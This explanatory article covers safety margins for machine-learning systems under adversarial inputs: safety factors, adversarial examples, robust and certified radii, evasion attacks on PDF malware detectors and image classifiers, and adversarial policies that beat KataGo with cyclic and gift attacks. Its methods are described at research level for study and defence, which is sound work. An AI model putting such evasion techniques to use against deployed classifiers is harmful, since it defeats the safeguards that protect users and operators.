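# Safety margins for AI systems under adversarial inputs

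## What a safety margin is, and what an adversarial input is

A safety margin is the difference between what a system can withstand and what its designers expect it to meet. Structural engineers have quantified such margins since the nineteenth century. Machine learning systems, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples rather than following hand-written rules, also need a margin because the inputs they receive in use are never quite the same as those they learned from. An adversarial input, or *adversarial example*, is an input that somebody has deliberately altered or chosen to make the system err, and the alteration can be too small for a human to see. Research on safety margins under adversarial inputs is about how large an alteration a system tolerates before its answer changes, and how to be sure of that figure.

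### Safety factors and safety margins in engineering

A safety factor is the ratio of the largest load a structure can bear without failing to the load it has to carry. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) gives the example of a bridge built with a safety factor of 2, which the engineer calculates to resist twice the maximum load it will meet in practice. A safety margin in the strict sense is a difference, such as the minimum distance between aircraft in Hansson's air traffic example. A bridge that fails just above 80 tonnes and carries at most 40 has a factor of 2 and a margin of 40 tonnes. If traffic increases the maximum load to 60 tonnes, the factor drops to about 1.33 and the margin to 20 tonnes.

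The size of the safety factor varies by field. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) sets a default factor of 1.5 for large aeroplanes. The rotorcraft rule in the eCFR, the code's online edition, defines the limit load as the largest load expected in service and the ultimate load as the limit load multiplied by the factor. Toxicologists divide instead of multiplying. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) describes how they start from a dose at which animals showed no harm, commonly divide it by 10 to allow for differences between animals and people, and often divide by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others.

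According to the standard accounts that Hansson summarises, a factor has to make up for five sources of failure:

1. loads higher than anyone foresaw,
2. material worse than anyone foresaw,
3. an imperfect theory of how the structure fails,
4. failure mechanisms that nobody knows about,
5. human error, for instance in the design.

Statistics can describe how loads and materials vary, so in principle an engineer could write down their probability distributions and calculate the chance of collapse. In practice, data are scarce at the extremes. Two distributions that fit the measurements equally well around the middle can differ enormously in the tails, where structures fail. Errors of theory and of calculation have no useful probabilities at all. Hansson remarks that it is difficult to see how a calculation could include an adjustment for the possibility that it is wrong. Engineers use safety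 factors where probabilities are unknown because a factor of 2, for example, gives some protection against a mistake that nobody can identify in advance. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, still find probabilistic analysis particularly useful for setting priorities and want it used alongside safety factors.

A safety factor typically guards against only one mechanism of failure, so the same part may need one factor for plastic deformation and another for fatigue.

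### Classifiers, and how researchers found adversarial inputs

Much of the research on adversarial inputs concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input $x$, which is a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and computes one score for every class on its list. Its answer is the class with the highest score:

$$f(x) = \arg\max_i F_i(x),$$

where $F_i(x)$ is the score of class $i$. The decision boundary consists of the inputs where there is a tie for the highest score, which is also the definition in *Does simple trump complex?* (2025). The boundary plays the part that the breaking load plays for a bridge. On one side of it the answer is "cat", on the other side it is something else.

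Spammers had been pushing messages across such boundaries for years, by misspelling suspicious words and adding innocent ones. Earlier formal work on this kind of evasion covered only linear classifiers and some related ones. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) extended it to any classifier whose score varies smoothly with the input, including neural networks. The attack starts from a malicious sample and changes it step by step in the direction that lowers the "malicious" score fastest, while staying within a set distance of the original. Biggio and colleagues tested it on detectors that look for malware in PDF files by counting structural keywords. Adding an object to a PDF is easy, but removing one tends to corrupt the file, so they let the attacker only add objects. An attacker who knew the detector got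 past a linear support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, almost every time with as few as 5 to 10 added keywords. An attacker who did not know the detector, and had to train a substitute on 100 sample files it had labelled, did only slightly worse.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in image recognition and gave adversarial examples their name. For an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they searched for the smallest change $r$ such that $f(x+r) = l$, with all pixel values staying in the permitted range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used an approximate search. In their best-known illustration, AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled every original photograph correctly but labelled every altered copy "ostrich", although a person would struggle to tell the copies from the originals. The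 average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, which is less than two steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. They picked the examples at random, and reported finding such a copy for every sample on every network they studied.

These inputs hardly ever arise by chance. On images of handwritten digits, chosen changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable to a person, but 51% of them were still classified correctly. In terms of Hansson's list, this was a failure mechanism unknown to the designers of image classifiers, and ordinary test results had given no sign of it. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial co-written by Biggio, credits the two groups with independent discoveries.

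### How to measure the size of a change

"Small" needs a measure. Researchers write the altered input as $x + \delta$ and call $\delta$ the perturbation. Two measures of its size dominate. The $\ell_2$ distance is ordinary straight-line distance, and the $\ell_\infty$ distance (also the *max norm*) is the largest change to any single number:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

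Suppose an image has three pixels with brightness (0.50, 0.20, 0.90), and someone changes it to (0.53, 0.16, 0.90). The perturbation is (0.03, −0.04, 0). Its $\ell_2$ size is $\sqrt{0.0009 + 0.0016} = 0.05$, and its $\ell_\infty$ size is 0.04. If all three pixels change by 0.04 instead, the $\ell_\infty$ size is still 0.04, but the $\ell_2$ size rises to about 0.069.

With more pixels, the larger of two changes under one measure can be the smaller under the other. The images of handwritten digits used in much of this research have 784 pixels. Shifting every pixel by 0.25 gives an $\ell_\infty$ size of 0.25 and an $\ell_2$ size of $0.25 \times \sqrt{784} = 7$. Turning one pixel from black to white gives a size of 1 under both measures. The single-pixel change is therefore larger in $\ell_\infty$ but much smaller in $\ell_2$.

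*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a reason for using $\ell_\infty$. An 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond differently when every pixel changes by less than that. The paper also reports changing the answer of the image classifier GoogLeNet with a perturbation of $\ell_\infty$ size 0.007, which is the size of the smallest bit after GoogLeNet converts the image to its own number scale. The largest perturbation that a designer allows for is the *perturbation budget*, written $\varepsilon$, and choosing it well is a separate problem.

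### Score margin, robust radius and required radius

Two quantities go by the name of margin in this literature. The score margin (many papers say *logit margin*) is the gap between the highest score and the second highest:

$$m(x) = F_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} F_j(x), \qquad y = f(x).$$

It comes free with every answer. Some authors, including those of *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), take $y$ to be the true class, in which case the margin is negative whenever the classifier is wrong. The robust radius is the distance from the input to the nearest place where the answer changes:

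$$r(x) = \inf\{\|\delta\| : f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)\}.$$

The robust radius corresponds to a bridge's reserve of strength, since it measures how much the input can be altered before the answer changes. Calculating it exactly is intractable for deep networks in general.

A one-dimensional example shows how much the score margin and the robust radius can differ. Suppose the input is a single number between 0 and 10, the two classes are "stop" and "go", and a curve plots the "stop" score minus the "go" score. The curve rises slowly from 1 at position 0 to 2 at position 6, then steeply to 8 at position 9, and then drops sharply, crossing zero at 9.2. An input at position 3 has a score margin of 1.5 and a robust radius of 6.2. An input at position 9 has a score margin of 8 but a robust radius of only 0.2, so a much smaller change to the input can flip its classification. Multiplying all the scores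 by ten would make every score margin ten times larger without moving the boundary between the classes. Working out one quantity from the other therefore requires knowing how steep the curve can be.

Score margin and robust radius are often correlated in networks trained to resist attack. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) tested a range of such networks on small colour photographs. It estimated the robust radius of 10,000 test images by searching for the nearest point on the boundary, then compared the ranking by radius with the ranking by score margin. The rank correlation was strong for most of the networks, up to 0.86, but weak for two of them, where the score margin was a poor guide to which images were vulnerable. Anyone who wants to use score margins as a quick way to flag vulnerable inputs therefore has to check the particular network first.

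The designer sets the last of the three terms, the required radius. It is the largest perturbation the designer foresees multiplied by a safety factor, just as an aircraft's ultimate load is its limit load multiplied by 1.5. If a designer foresees changes of up to 2/255 per pixel and wants a factor of 2, the required radius is 4/255 in $\ell_\infty$. Machine learning papers usually give only one number, the budget $\varepsilon$, without specifying how much of it is foreseen perturbation and how much is reserve.

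### Robust accuracy and certified robust accuracy

A radius belongs to one input. To describe a whole classifier, researchers fix $\varepsilon$ and count over a test set of $n$ inputs $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$. Robust accuracy is the share that the classifier gets right and keeps right under every perturbation within the budget:

$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\, f(x_i + \delta) = y_i \ \text{ for every } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \,\right],$$

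where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. At $\varepsilon = 0$ this is clean accuracy, the ordinary share of correct answers. Nobody can try every $\delta$, so the true value usually stays out of reach. Certified robust accuracy replaces it with something that a computer can work out. Let $C(x)$ be a certified radius, meaning a distance within which someone has proved that the answer does not change. Then

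$$\mathrm{CRA}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\, f(x_i) = y_i \ \text{ and } \ C(x_i) \ge \varepsilon \,\right].$$

Empirical methods use attacks to find an altered input that changes the system's answer. The size of that alteration is an upper limit on the robust radius. Certified methods prove that no alteration up to some size changes the answer, and that size is a lower limit on the radius.

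Suppose a classifier gets 95 of 100 test images right, an attack within the budget overturns 33 of those, and 48 have certificates of at least $\varepsilon$. The true robust accuracy is then between 48% and 62%. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues at the train maker Alstom recommend setting lower and upper limits for single inputs in the same way. When the lower limit is too small, they would pass the case to a slower method or to a person.

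The upper limit is open to some doubt, because an attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the strength of the classifier. In Biggio and colleagues' PDF experiments, neural networks looked much sturdier than support vector machines against the basic attack. But the attack searched by following the slope of the classifier's score, and the networks' scores were nearly flat over large regions, where the search could stall. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the search towards legitimate files, many more of the malicious files evaded detection.

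The lower limit has a different gap. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate establishes that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. A certificate can be sound even when the classifier is confidently wrong about an image. Both formulas therefore count only inputs that the classifier gets right, and the guarantee is weaker in use, where nobody has the true labels.

### Varshney's safety reserves

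The idea of using safety reserves in machine learning came from general safety engineering, not from research on attacks. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) adopted a scheme from *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008), which sorted 24 principles into four groups: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. Varshney objects that standard training, which minimises the average loss over the training data, addresses risk, where the probabilities are known, but not uncertainty, where they are unknown. For example, the training data may come from different conditions than those in which the model is used, or a medical model may be used on only a handful of patients, for whom a low average loss gives little assurance.

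To build in a reserve, let $\theta$ stand for whatever the designer does not know about the conditions of use. Let $R(h,\theta)$ be the expected loss of model $h$ under $\theta$, and $R^*(\theta)$ the loss of the best model that one could have built knowing $\theta$. The designer then chooses $h$ so as to keep one of these two quantities small:

$$\max_\theta \frac{R(h,\theta)}{R^*(\theta)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_\theta \left( R(h,\theta) - R^*(\theta) \right).$$

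The ratio corresponds to a safety factor and the difference to a safety margin, and the case that is worst by one measure may not be worst by the other. Suppose a diagnostic model errs on 3% of cases in one hospital, where the best possible model would err on 2%, and on 14% in another, where the best would err on 10%. The ratio is worse in the first hospital (1.5 against 1.4), but the difference is worse in the second (4 percentage points against 1). The analogy with bridges is somewhat loose, because a bridge's safety factor is strength divided by load and should be large, while Varshney's ratio measures a shortfall and should stay close to 1. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) uses the same kind of ratio for fairness, limiting a protected group's risk of harm to at most 5/4 of everyone else's.

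Varshney also gives a warning that applies to the robust radius. Distance from the decision boundary is a reasonable sign of how far to trust an answer where training data are plentiful. Where there are few or none, the boundary's position reflects the assumptions built into the model, and Varshney calls the distance "fairly meaningless". An unusual input can be far from any boundary and still get the wrong answer.

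Varshney's examples of $\theta$ include class frequencies and mistaken labels, which nobody chooses in order to do harm. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2019) made that restriction explicit in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*. They defined the safety margin as the difference between a model's performance on its training set and its performance in the open world, and they classed deliberate manipulation of inputs as a security issue rather than a safety issue. Hansson had already asked whether safe design in engineering includes protection against criminals and terrorists, but did not settle the question. The distinction between safety and security does not change how the robust radius is calculated. Brau and colleagues use the word "attack" for brevity and note that their mathematics does not require intent.

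## Why margins set for typical conditions fail against an adversary

An engineer can estimate the largest load on a bridge, multiply it by 2, and expect the reserve to cover most surprises, because traffic does not grow heavier when a girder is weak. An attacker looks for the weak girder and puts the load there. With a classifier, an attacker can search thousands of input numbers for a weakness, so the effect of a chosen disturbance can exceed that of a chance one by far more than the factors of 1.5 or 2 that engineers use.

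### Random and chosen changes to a linear classifier

The simplest case is a classifier with two classes that computes a single score,

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b,$$

where $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, $w$ holds one weight for each of them, and the sign of the score decides the answer. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$. Among all perturbations of a given length, the one that points straight along $w$ changes the score most, by $\|w\|\,\|\delta\|$. The shortest perturbation that brings the score to zero therefore has length

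$$r(x) = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|},$$

which is the robust radius in $\ell_2$.

Now let the direction be random. Draw a direction $v$ of length 1 and move a distance $t$ along it, so that the score changes by $t\,(w \cdot v)$. If we turn the coordinate axes so that the first one points along $w$, then $w \cdot v = \|w\|\,v_1$. The squares of the $d$ coordinates of $v$ add up to 1, and a random direction favours none of them, so $v_1^2$ averages $1/d$ and $v_1$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. To bring the score to zero, the random change needs a length of about

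$$t \approx \sqrt{d}\;\frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|} = \sqrt{d}\; r(x).$$

Nearly all of a random change is in directions that don't affect the score. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 numbers, which gives a factor of $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$. A 224×224 image has 150,528 numbers, which gives a factor of about 388.

Suppose a linear classifier of 32×32 color images has a robust radius of 0.25 on some image, with brightness running from 0 to 1. The designer expects camera noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 on each color value. This noise would have to shift the score by 12.5 standard deviations to change the answer, which has a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-36}$. Even with four times as much noise, the answer would change less than once in a thousand trials, so by that standard the safety factor is 4. But the expected noise has a total length of $0.02 \times 55 \approx 1.1$, and an attacker who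 chooses the direction of the perturbation needs a length of only 0.25. Against an attacker allowed the same length as the noise, the safety factor is $0.25/1.1$, or about 0.23, and the classifier fails. Spread evenly over the image, a change of length 0.25 is little more than one step per color value on the usual scale of 0 to 255. In a 224×224 image, it would be about a sixth of a step.

The max norm gives a similar result. If every number may change by $\varepsilon$ and all the weights have size $a$, an attacker who gives each change the same sign as its weight shifts the score by $\varepsilon d a$, while random signs typically shift it by about $\varepsilon \sqrt{d}\, a$. The ratio is again $\sqrt{d}$, though it is smaller when a few weights are much larger than the rest.

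### Curved boundaries and partly random noise

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied cases between random noise and a free choice of direction. The attacker is limited to $m$ directions out of $d$, chosen at random, and finds the shortest successful perturbation that uses only those directions. For linear classifiers, they proved that its length is about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the robust radius. This factor is 1 when the attacker has a free choice ($m = d$) and of the order of $\sqrt{d}$ when there is only one random direction ($m = 1$), although in that case it varies a lot because some directions run almost parallel to the boundary. A neural network's boundary is not flat, and they also worked out how close to flat it has to be for the factor to hold.

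For curved boundaries, they measure the bending with balls. At each point of the boundary, take the largest ball that touches it there while staying on one side. A flat boundary has room for balls of any size, and a sharply bent one only for small balls. The curvature $\kappa$ is 1 divided by the radius of the ball at the most sharply bent point. If the robust radius $r$ satisfies roughly

$$\kappa\, r \le 0.2\, \frac{m}{d},$$

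then with high probability the partly random perturbation has a length between about 0.9 and 1.5 times $\sqrt{d/m}\; r$. Those round figures apply when $m$ is at least a few hundred. For a single random direction both the condition and the guarantee are much worse.

Fawzi and colleagues could not calculate $\kappa$ for real networks, so they tested the prediction directly. On four image classifiers, with 1,000 images each, they measured the shortest perturbation within random sets of directions that changed the classification, and compared it with an attack's estimate of the robust radius. Even when the attacker could use only a hundredth of the directions, the average ratio was within 10% of $\sqrt{d/m}$ for every network. The boundaries also looked nearly flat when plotted, except where boundaries between different pairs of classes meet.

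An attacker does not need full control of the input. If they can change it only along a random 1% of the directions, the perturbation has to be only 10 times the robust radius, which may still be too small to see. Fawzi and colleagues changed a network's answer to "pineapple" by adding faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" to a photograph, and the result looked the same as the original.

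### From errors in noise to the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the same geometry in the other direction. They started from how often a classifier errs on noisy copies of an image and calculated how close the nearest error must be. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on every number shifts a linear score by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|$. The error rate is therefore $\mu = \Phi(-r/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Solving for the radius gives

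$$r = -\sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

If a classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of an image at $\sigma = 0.1$, the nearest error is about 0.23 from the original image. This would be unremarkable in three dimensions, where the noise typically has a length of 0.17. But images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32 photographs in ten classes, have 3,072 dimensions, and there the noise has a length of about 5.54. So even though the classifier gets 99% of the noisy copies right, it has an error more than 20 times closer to the original image than those copies are.

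Ford and colleagues checked the formula on networks for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then used an attack to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the straight-line prediction. A network trained on adversarial examples deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted.

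The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related result for decision boundaries of any shape. If a classifier errs on a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies of an image, with $\mu$ below one half, then the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. A flat boundary attains this limit, so no other shape with the same error rate gives a larger median distance. Because the theorem concerns noisy copies, it does not prove that the clean image has an error nearby. Ford and colleagues rely on their measurements for that claim.

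The formula also shows that, for the nearest error to be 0.5 away, a linear classifier's error rate under noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ must be below 3 in 10 million. Ten thousand noisy copies are too few to distinguish that rate from one a hundred times higher.

### Whether robustness to natural corruptions carries over

Gaussian noise is only one of the disturbances that can affect a camera image. ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2018, applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and pixelation, at five levels of severity. Ford and colleagues used it and its CIFAR-10 counterpart to compare training on images with added Gaussian noise to training on adversarial examples. Both raised the average score on the CIFAR-10 version. Noise training helped more against noise, while adversarial training helped more against blur. Noise training also made the network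 harder to attack, though less so than adversarial training.

The averages include large losses on some corruptions. On the most severe contrast corruption, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 55% accurate, compared with about 85% for the ordinary network. On ImageNet, noise training raised a network's average score from 45.0% to 52.6% but lowered its accuracy in fog from 60% to 54%. So a wider margin against small changes to each pixel is not evidence of a wider margin against fog, which changes the whole image smoothly and by a large amount.

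A poor result on corrupted images suggests that a model is vulnerable to attack, since frequent errors in noise go with a nearby error. A good result is much weaker evidence that the model is robust. If the boundary is flat, an error rate of 0.1%, which looks excellent on a benchmark, still means the nearest error is only about $3.1\sigma$ away.

Even without an adversary, JPEG compression can sharply lower a benchmark score. At the highest level of Gaussian noise, the noise-trained ImageNet network was 57% accurate when Ford and colleagues added the noise in memory, but 10% accurate on the published benchmark files, which contain the same corruption but had also been JPEG-compressed. The two versions are hard for a person to tell apart.

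### A separate defect, or ordinary error?

Ford and colleagues conclude that it is unsurprising to find adversarial examples so close to correctly classified images. On their account, these are ordinary errors that happen to lie nearby, and explaining them requires no strange property of the decision boundary. "Ordinary errors" here means errors on noisy images. Adversarial training often increases error on clean images, which is a separate quantity.

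A rival explanation attributes the vulnerability to what the classifier has learned. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) lists this among the structural accounts of vulnerability and credits Ilyas and colleagues (2019) with the idea of robust and non-robust features. A non-robust feature is a pattern that predicts the label in ordinary data but that a small perturbation can reverse. A classifier that relies on such patterns can have excellent test accuracy, and improving its accuracy further may not move the decision boundary farther from the inputs.

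The two accounts make different predictions about what happens when either noise tolerance or robust radius improves. If adversarial examples are ordinary errors, both should rise together. In Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments they did, but unevenly, with noise training improving noise tolerance more and adversarial training improving robust radius more. Several published defences that later attacks had broken also failed to improve noise tolerance, which fits the ordinary-error account and makes testing in noise an easy first check on a new defence. However, an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits became more robust to small perturbations without becoming more tolerant of noise, which Ford and colleagues attribute to a decision boundary that is far from flat.

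Error rates in noise roughly predict how far a photograph is from the nearest error, which supports Ford and colleagues on the question of scale. The evidence is weaker that reducing ordinary error would be a remedy. A network they trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise of $\sigma = 0.15$ classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. A useful radius requires error rates many orders of magnitude lower than that 22.5% test error.

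### A large score margin that vanishes within 0.07

A measurement by Brau and colleagues shows how little we can infer about the robust radius from a confident answer. They plotted the score margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. One of them, a ResNet-56 (a common type of image classifier with 56 layers), had a score margin of 10.2 at the image, which fell to zero within an $\ell_2$ distance of about 0.07. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of that length, spread evenly across the image, changes each value by about a third of one brightness step.

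The other network was Lipschitz-bounded, which means its construction limits how fast its scores can change as the input changes. Its certified radius for the same image was about 0.24. Since 0.07 is an upper limit on the ResNet-56's robust radius and 0.24 is a lower limit on the other network's, the other network's robust radius on this image is at least 3.4 times as large. One image cannot establish how the two networks compare in general, but it shows that a score margin of 10 does not guarantee a large robust radius.

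### What a failure rate on test data means

A failure rate estimated on test data is an average over inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. If 10,000 random inputs produce no failure, a standard statistical rule puts the failure rate below about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. The rule assumes that later inputs come from the same source and that nobody picks them with the classifier's weaknesses in mind. Let $E$ be the set of inputs on which the classifier errs and $D$ the distribution of ordinary inputs. The test estimates

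$$P_{x \sim D}\left[\, x \in E \,\right],$$

while an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ succeeds with a probability of up to

$$P_{x \sim D}\left[\, x + \delta \in E \ \text{ for some } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \,\right].$$

The probability that chance noise changes a model's answer can be practically zero even when the probability that an attacker can change it is 1. In the linear example above, chance noise had a probability of $4 \times 10^{-36}$ of changing the answer, but an attacker could change it every time with a perturbation a quarter as long. A larger test set gives a more precise estimate of the failure rate under chance noise, but doesn't bring that estimate any closer to the failure rate under attack. Brau and colleagues point out that testing against known cases gives no guarantee about untested perturbations.

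Even without a clever attack, an adversary can find failures by trying many inputs. If a system fails on 1 random input in 10,000, someone who submits 50,000 random inputs has a better than 99% chance of finding a failure, and can then reuse that input as long as the system does not change.

Huang distinguishes whether a failure exists near an input from whether a particular attack can find it. A model can have many nearby failures that a given attack does not find efficiently. The effort needed to find a failure is therefore a separate safety margin, and researchers have measured it in detail for the board game Go.

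### The attacks on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and the game ends when both players pass. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when the attacks began, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. The number of *visits* measures how much KataGo searches before each move. With enough search, it is far stronger than any human professional.

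Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Like any other player, these adversaries could only place stones or pass. During training they could also query KataGo's network on any position, but they could not see its weights. They played against fixed copies of KataGo, facing stronger ones as they improved, and learned only from their own moves. Their search used KataGo's network to predict its replies.

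Training the first adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules, then passed too, which ended the game. Wang and colleagues patched this by preventing KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

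Repeating the attack against the patched program exposed a more serious weakness. The second adversary lures KataGo into building a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. This *cyclic attack* won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search and 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is already well beyond human strength. Against the unpatched program, it won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which requires over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo, and it plays so badly that amateurs beat it.

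Two other superhuman Go programs shared the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, including one after giving it nine free stones at the start. People had played against KataGo and used it for analysis for years, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

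From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of the program's training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. After Wang and colleagues trained it further, it started winning again with a slightly different version of the same trick.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which by then had run more than twice as long. Against it they found new cyclic attacks and a *gift attack*, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. The second defence alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small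 neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe and that this rule fails on large rings.

All three defences failed against new attacks. The win rates in the first four rows of the table come from Wang and colleagues. The others come from Tseng and colleagues, except the 27%, which comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the defence study on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI.

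| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | first cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo 2022, no defence | first cyclic attack | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on ring positions | retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on ring positions | retrained cyclic attack | 100,000 | 17.5% |
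| KataGo December 2023, same defence | new cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo December 2023, same defence | new cyclic attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo December 2023, same defence | gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo May 2024, same defence | new cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | separately trained cyclic attack | 512 | 81% |
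| KataGo after nine rounds | separately trained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The two defences that trained KataGo against known attacks largely held against those attacks, and more search usually lowered the attacker's win rate. The separately trained attack on the nine-round version stalled at a 4% win rate when KataGo searched 4,096 visits, even after 1,401 GPU-days of compute. But the attacker from the last round beat the same network in 42% of games at sixteen times as much search, so the 4% reflected the limits of one attack more than the strength of the defence. The successful attacks also used much less compute than had gone into training their targets: 26% as much for the attacker from the last round and 6% for the gift attack.

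Go programs remain vulnerable to adversarial attacks, even though Go should be a favourable case for robustness. The attacker can make only legal moves, the program is far better than its human opponents, and in every training game it faced an opponent trying to win. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause, because it gives a program little incentive to explore positions that it and its copy misjudge in the same way. They still think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might close the gap, since defending against any fixed attack took little computation. Over their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

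KataGo's training site announced the first official release with transformer networks in July 2026, describing them as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. The main training run began switching to them in August. The announcements include no results against cyclic attacks. Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost to such an attack, so the change of architecture alone is no reason to expect the new networks to resist one.

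## Stating which inputs the margin must cover

The designer of a classifier has to decide which attacks to plan for, whereas a bridge designer can consult traffic counts and weather records to find the load to plan for. The classifier's designer writes these decisions down as a *threat model*, which specifies the changes an attacker can make to an input, what the attacker knows about the system, and how much effort the design assumes the attacker will make. Every margin is relative to a threat model, so a classifier that withstands every faint change to a photograph can still fail when somebody tilts the camera.

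*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines terms for these decisions. It groups attacks on predictive systems by goal. An *availability breakdown* stops other users from getting timely answers, an *integrity violation* makes the system give the answers the attacker wants, and a *privacy compromise* leaks information about the system's training data or parameters. Attackers use adversarial inputs to cause integrity violations, and using them against a finished model is called *evasion*. Corrupting the training data or the model itself is called *poisoning*. A margin around each input does not help if poisoned data have already made the answer wrong.

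### What the attacker can change

Evasion usually requires *testing data control*, the ability to alter the inputs that a finished model receives. An attacker who uploads an image file controls every pixel and can spread a faint change across the whole picture, while one who can only place things in front of a camera can change a small area by as much as they like. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed eyeglass frames that led face recognition systems to miss the wearer or mistake them for someone else, and black and white stickers that made a classifier misread road signs. Physical attacks like these have to keep working when the distance, angle, lighting and camera change.

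Rotating or shifting a picture changes almost every pixel, often by a lot, but one angle and two distances describe the whole change. A tester can therefore try nearly all small rotations and shifts on a grid, which is impossible when 3,072 colour values can each change separately. Other kinds of input have their own limits. A malicious program must still run after the attacker has altered it, and text cannot be changed by a tiny amount in the way a pixel can be made slightly darker.

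Natural disturbances belong in the specification too. *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, by Awadid and Robert, describes the method of Confiance.ai, a French research programme on machine learning in safety-critical systems. The engineer writes each requirement as the largest tolerable deviation in the model's behaviour at a given intensity of disturbance. The test disturbances represent the effects of physical problems, such as motion blur from a vibrating camera or missing rows of pixels from a failing sensor. If the model narrowly misses the requirement, the engineer can lower the intensity until it passes. This is a reasonable way to find what the model withstands, but the lower figure should not replace the requirement, because the camera will still vibrate as much in use.

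### What the attacker knows and how often they can try

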